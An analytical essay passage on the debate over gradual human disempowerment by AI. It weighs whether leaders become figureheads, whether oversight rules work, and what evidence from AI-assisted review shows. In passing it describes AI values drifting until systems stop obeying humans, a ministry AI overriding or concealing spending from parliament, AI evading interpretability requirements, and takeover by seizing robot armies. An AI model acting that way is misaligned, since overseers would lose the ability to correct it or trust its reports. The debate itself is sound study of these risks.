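Davidson also gave a reason to postpone most work on the problem. Gradual disempowerment would happen slowly enough for people to study it as it developed, with help from powerful AI, whereas by the time an AI takeover or a coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond.

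Zvi Mowshowitz was partly sympathetic. His own fallback was to ask an aligned superintelligence for a solution, and he thought this a much better plan than asking AI to solve alignment, because the AI would already be trustworthy by then. But in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he warned against making it the main plan, since people might take irreversible steps first. For example, making human-level AI generally available could greatly reduce the remaining options.

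Jan Kulveit was more impatient with this answer. His 2025 essay "Shell Games and Flinches" compares some responses to the paper to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem keeps moving so that nobody has to face it. One example is leaving the problem to future AI. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he distrusted this approach because people's values are inconsistent, and a system that tries to work out what they imply could reach very bad conclusions. He conceded that existing AI systems already do a lot of this and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

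Mowshowitz's objection is the more useful of the two because it identifies when delegation would fail. Davidson's plan works if trustworthy AI arrives before people give up something they cannot take back. A slow decline is easier to notice than a coup, but noticing it does not show which step will be the last that people can reverse.

### Whether losing control would be bad

Davidson welcomed a handover to aligned AI because he thought people make bad decisions. He described humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compared leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thought refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

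Matthew Barnett, who soon afterwards co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, went further. About two years before the paper's critics took up the subject, he had described a future in which humans give AI "all the keys of power" but keep "nominal titles of power", and the AI systems' values then drift until the systems stop listening to humans. He called this outcome very bad, but later said he should have distinguished violent disempowerment from a peaceful, lawful transfer of power, which he thought would probably be good or at least neutral.

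The day *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett posted a comment comparing humans to the aristocrats who lost relative power in the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. He argued that AI systems with their own goals could likewise trade peacefully with humans, and that the systems' interests might matter morally too.

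Ian Turner, another commenter, asked what humans would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they could live off their property, as retired people do now, with laws to protect them. Turner doubted that such laws would bind superintelligent AI, and compared them to a law passed by chimpanzees to keep humans out of their habitat. He added that if AI systems earned a higher return on capital than humans, they would eventually own all the capital. Humans could avoid that by having equally capable AI invest for them, as Davidson proposed, but that AI would have to be loyal, whereas Barnett's peaceful future was meant to work even with AI that pursues separate goals.

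## Whether formal authority and demands for accountability keep leaders' decisions real

Tom Davidson expected the people with formal power over a state to keep that power if researchers solved alignment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he accepted that citizens might lose influence once the state no longer needed their work. But he saw no argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* for why a state would start to act against the people who formally run it, and he found it hard to picture how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the heads of the AI companies would lose power. Jan Kulveit replied in the comments with the debate's most direct argument about figureheads.

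### Whom a government's AI would serve

Davidson had no objection to politicians relying on AI for advice and drafting, provided the AI was well aligned. Kulveit asked whom it would be aligned to. If the US government's AI systems serve the American state in general, he argued, no human principal has real power and people "just rubber-stamp". If the systems serve a particular person, such as the president, the country moves from a republic to a personal dictatorship, which he expected both the state and its citizens to fight.

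Suppose the finance minister wants to spend an extra billion on a programme that her ministry considers wasteful. An AI system built to serve the ministry might keep producing drafts without the money, giving good reasons each time. A system built to serve her would include the money, and might also help her hide the cost from parliament if she asked. Building the system to serve the ministry could protect the country from a bad minister, but it could also turn a good one into a figurehead.

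Human civil servants already work somewhere between Kulveit's two cases. They carry out a minister's lawful instructions even when they disagree, but are supposed to refuse unlawful ones. Developers could in principle build AI to do the same, and the minister would then make real decisions within the limits of her office. Somebody would have to define those limits in writing and specify what the system should do when the minister, the cabinet and the law conflict. Whoever writes and revises those instructions would hold much of the power that now comes with the office.

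Kulveit assumed that AI in institutions would follow the institutions' interests and not those of their nominal heads. He also rejected Davidson's picture of a few dozen people controlling states and large companies. In his view, the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the organisation than to its principal. This is true of many top jobs, since a chief executive who lost interest in profit would probably not last long. But if leaders have always been servants in this sense, that doesn't show that AI will make them figureheads. A servant of the institution can still choose how to serve it, and the figurehead claim is that leaders would lose that choice too.

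In reply, Davidson asked what would make a government's AI loyal to the state rather than to its officeholders, and why the officeholders wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. Kulveit was on holiday, and the participant who answered on his behalf responded to Davidson's points about investment, income and culture but not to these questions.

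One possible answer to the first question is that officeholders might knowingly choose AI that is loyal to institutions rather than to them. A president who makes the army's AI obey the president personally also makes it obey whoever wins the next election. Legislators would have even more reason to object to such an AI. Leaders accept constitutional limits partly because the limits also bind their successors, and they could accept AI that resists them for the same reason. In a constitutional state today, though, the power that one officeholder gives up mostly goes to other people, such as judges and members of parliament. Kulveit's prediction requires those people to become rubber stamps as well.

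Davidson's second question matters even if the first has a good answer. A system that resists the minister to protect the public might make her a figurehead without making the public worse off. Kulveit would presumably reply that an institution's interests can differ from its formal goals, since he had written of AI serving "institutions and institutional interests". A ministry formally exists to manage public money, but it may also benefit from a larger budget and fewer questions from parliament.

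Part of this disagreement was about the word "aligned". Kulveit meant only that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thought people could all lose power even if AI met that standard. He agreed that they would not if "aligned" meant something as ambitious as carrying out what humanity would want on reflection. Davidson thought that if AI met the modest standard, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. His main reservation was that a system might settle conflicts badly and hide it. How AI settles such conflicts matters a good deal for officeholders, because a minister's wishes are only one set among several.

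### Kings who kept their crowns

Kulveit saw no reason to expect formal power to keep producing real power. He noted that many things in the United Kingdom, such as collecting taxes, are done in the name of a king who does not decide them. David Duvenaud made the same comparison in his interview with 80,000 Hours, asking how kings who once owned everything and had absolute power became figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre and a very small share of the surplus.

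Duvenaud thought the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution might be an even better example. The aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. They could see what was happening but largely missed out on the new wealth, and as far as he understood, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Matthew Barnett had found the same example reassuring because most other people gained. The example suggests that connections and good information may not be enough to protect officeholders, although the aristocrats lacked the superhuman advisers that Davidson expects leaders to have.

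A commenter under Davidson's notes objected that kings did not lose their powers through subtle drift. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded after the people rebelled. His son regained the throne but had to accept more restrictions. James II also defied Parliament and lost the crown to a successor who agreed to give up most royal powers. Britain later lost its American colonies over unpopular taxes, and Louis XVI was beheaded in France. In the commenter's telling, British kings gave up their remaining powers at Parliament's polite request only after these events. By analogy, AI systems would seize some countries by force and the others would surrender without a fight, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to what the paper describes.

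This objection is a good one. Although the British monarchy is strong evidence that a title can outlive its power, it gives little reason to think the holder will fail to notice the loss. The kings in the commenter's account knew what they were losing, and several fought to keep it, as Davidson would expect presidents and chief executives to do. The later kings fit the figurehead claim better because they gave way peacefully, but only after seeing what had happened to their predecessors.

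The same commenter suggested a gentler cause that resembles the paper's argument about culture. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and some kings and aristocrats who read their work came to sincerely believe that the people should have more power. AI systems that produce most of what leaders read might persuade them in a similar way. The commenter thought this was a real danger but saw a difference. The court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire because no royalist was as witty. If AI makes wit easy to produce, a group with 1% of the content-producing systems might make material about as engaging as that of a rival group with 99%, and leaders could read whichever they preferred.

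Kulveit was less optimistic about what powerful people choose to read. He wrote that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, often by people with almost no money, influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replied that the ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power, and that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. Even if somebody else has shaped a leader's opinions, she isn't a figurehead as long as she acts on them, because she still decides what happens.

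Another participant questioned whether kings ever had the absolute power that Duvenaud took as his starting point. Medieval kings nominally had it, but they depended on nobles, who could remove a king they disliked enough. The nobles kept the crown because they needed a court whose rulings everyone accepted, to settle disputes with less bloodshed. Once kings began to gather the power they had long claimed, that reason for having a king disappeared. On this account, a formal office survives because it is useful to the people with real power. Presidents might keep their offices in an automated state for a similar reason, if rival agencies and companies needed a signature that all of them would respect. A president would then still have some influence, because refusing to sign would harm the others.

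Duvenaud's account of coups shows how a leader's signature could lose its force. If someone announces on the radio today that he is the new president, officials can call soldiers they know to find out whether it is true. The plotter also has to persuade many commanders and soldiers, any of whom may refuse. If the army consists of robots, a few people with administrator access could take over without persuading anyone, and the rest of the government might be unable to tell who was in charge. The lawful president would then be a figurehead for whoever had the access. But machines that accept orders only from the lawful officeholder might protect her better than human soldiers do.

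### Why someone has to answer for the decision

Another argument that leaders will keep real power is that voters, courts and shareholders expect a person to answer for important decisions. If an AI-drafted budget closes the wrong hospitals, the minister has to explain it to parliament, and blaming the AI is unlikely to save her career. She has a selfish reason to understand the draft before she signs it and to send it back if she can't defend it. Her opponents have an equally selfish reason to look for what she missed, and they can use their own AI to do it. This pressure applies even if the AI is better and faster than she is. It could also counteract the competition that Zvi Mowshowitz fears, if customers, insurers and voters avoid organisations in which nobody takes responsibility.

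In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected people and organisations to keep control of AI, and a growing share of human work to consist of exercising that control. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan took a similar view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

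A budget is mostly open-ended, since no calculation can settle whether a hospital matters more than a road. If the gap lasts, a minister's judgment will remain useful and she will have real decisions to answer for. However, this is an inference from a general argument about AI and society, and Kapoor and his co-authors do not treat existing institutions as sufficient but call for reforming them.

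Davidson thought that giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could fix many problems of oversight. It could read the whole budget for a voter with ten minutes to spare. Duvenaud doubted that governments would allow it. He said nearly everyone agrees that AI should not help people build bombs, but it is less clear whether a government would let it help them organise a really effective protest. He could imagine governments having AI that does whatever they say, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions".

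He also expected governments to restrict protest. In the interview's published highlights, he argued that states can tolerate civil disobedience because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of people had that time, he thought, a state that let them protest as effectively as they can now would collapse. Both predictions weaken the hope that voters will keep officeholders attentive. But leaders who escape accountability by banning protests and choosing which AI their critics may use are still exercising power, so they aren't figureheads.

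### Overseers who cannot refuse

The paper's proposals include rules that require human oversight of key decisions. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz doubted that such rules would achieve much, even if governments managed to enforce them. He questioned the value of an overseer who doesn't understand what is happening and knows that she can't make good decisions, that she is often the main cause of delay, and that she will probably be replaced if she starts arguing with the AI. Other people would agree to act as an AI's "sock puppet" and put their names to any decision it made. He expected most people to be acting under AI direction anyway, so he thought the rule would mainly add an annoying extra step.

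This is a serious reply to the accountability argument, because the threat of blame gives the minister a reason to judge the draft but not the ability to do so. It may even encourage her to defer to the system. If the system is usually right, she causes a scandal when she overrules it and is wrong, but when she follows it into a mistake, she has at least done what any sensible colleague would have done.

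Suppose, for illustration, that the system sends the minister 1,000 drafts and 20 of them contain a serious error. She catches half of those, but also wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 sound drafts. She then refuses 59 drafts, 49 of them by mistake. Anyone reading her record would see that about five out of six refusals were mistaken. Her oversight is still worth having if a serious error does at least about five times as much damage as a needless delay. That may well be true of a decision to go to war, but it probably isn't true of most routine spending. Accountability is therefore more likely to keep leaders exercising their own judgment in a few grave decisions than in the daily business of government.

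Mowshowitz's point about replacement applies more directly to a clerk than to a president, whom no manager can dismiss for being slow. An elected leader's party or voters can remove her, but they may want her to slow things down. Duvenaud expected voters to want this and governments to be too constrained to do it. He noted that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons. The comparison supports his claim that governments keep some of the most important questions away from voters. It gives weaker support to the claim that leaders will become figureheads, because leaders did decide to build the weapons.

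The paper also suggests cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous, and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. Mowshowitz thought the norms would hold only if people could see who broke them and had enough leverage to punish those who did. He expected the requirement to become increasingly burdensome, and AI systems to find ways around it by default. Accountability depends on the same two conditions as the norms. Shareholders who want to punish a chief executive for rubber-stamping need the votes to remove her and a way to tell whether she considered a decision or just signed it.

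### Evidence from people who check AI's work

The British government's Consult tool, which sorted responses on the water sector, gives a rough idea of how long careful checking takes. Experts spent eleven times as long checking the results as the tool had taken to produce them. Officials were evidently willing to spend that time when the tool was new and the subject was politically sensitive. But the review took up more than 90% of the combined time, so anyone who wanted to speed the process up further would try to shorten it first. The experts also had an easier task than a minister has, because they could check the themes against the responses, while a minister would have to judge choices that have no correct answer.

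*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) tracked 802 software developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against the fear that people lose control as soon as machines multiply their work. But a change is reversed only when someone notices a problem, so the figure would miss undetected flaws.

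The comparison with leaders is loose in other ways. The developers were following an order from above, whereas nobody sets a president a quota. People also usually notice faulty software, because it crashes or customers complain, and the firm can then restore the old version. A budget that underfunds the wrong hospitals may do its damage over several years. By the time anyone is sure of the damage, a different minister may be in office, and there is no earlier version to restore.
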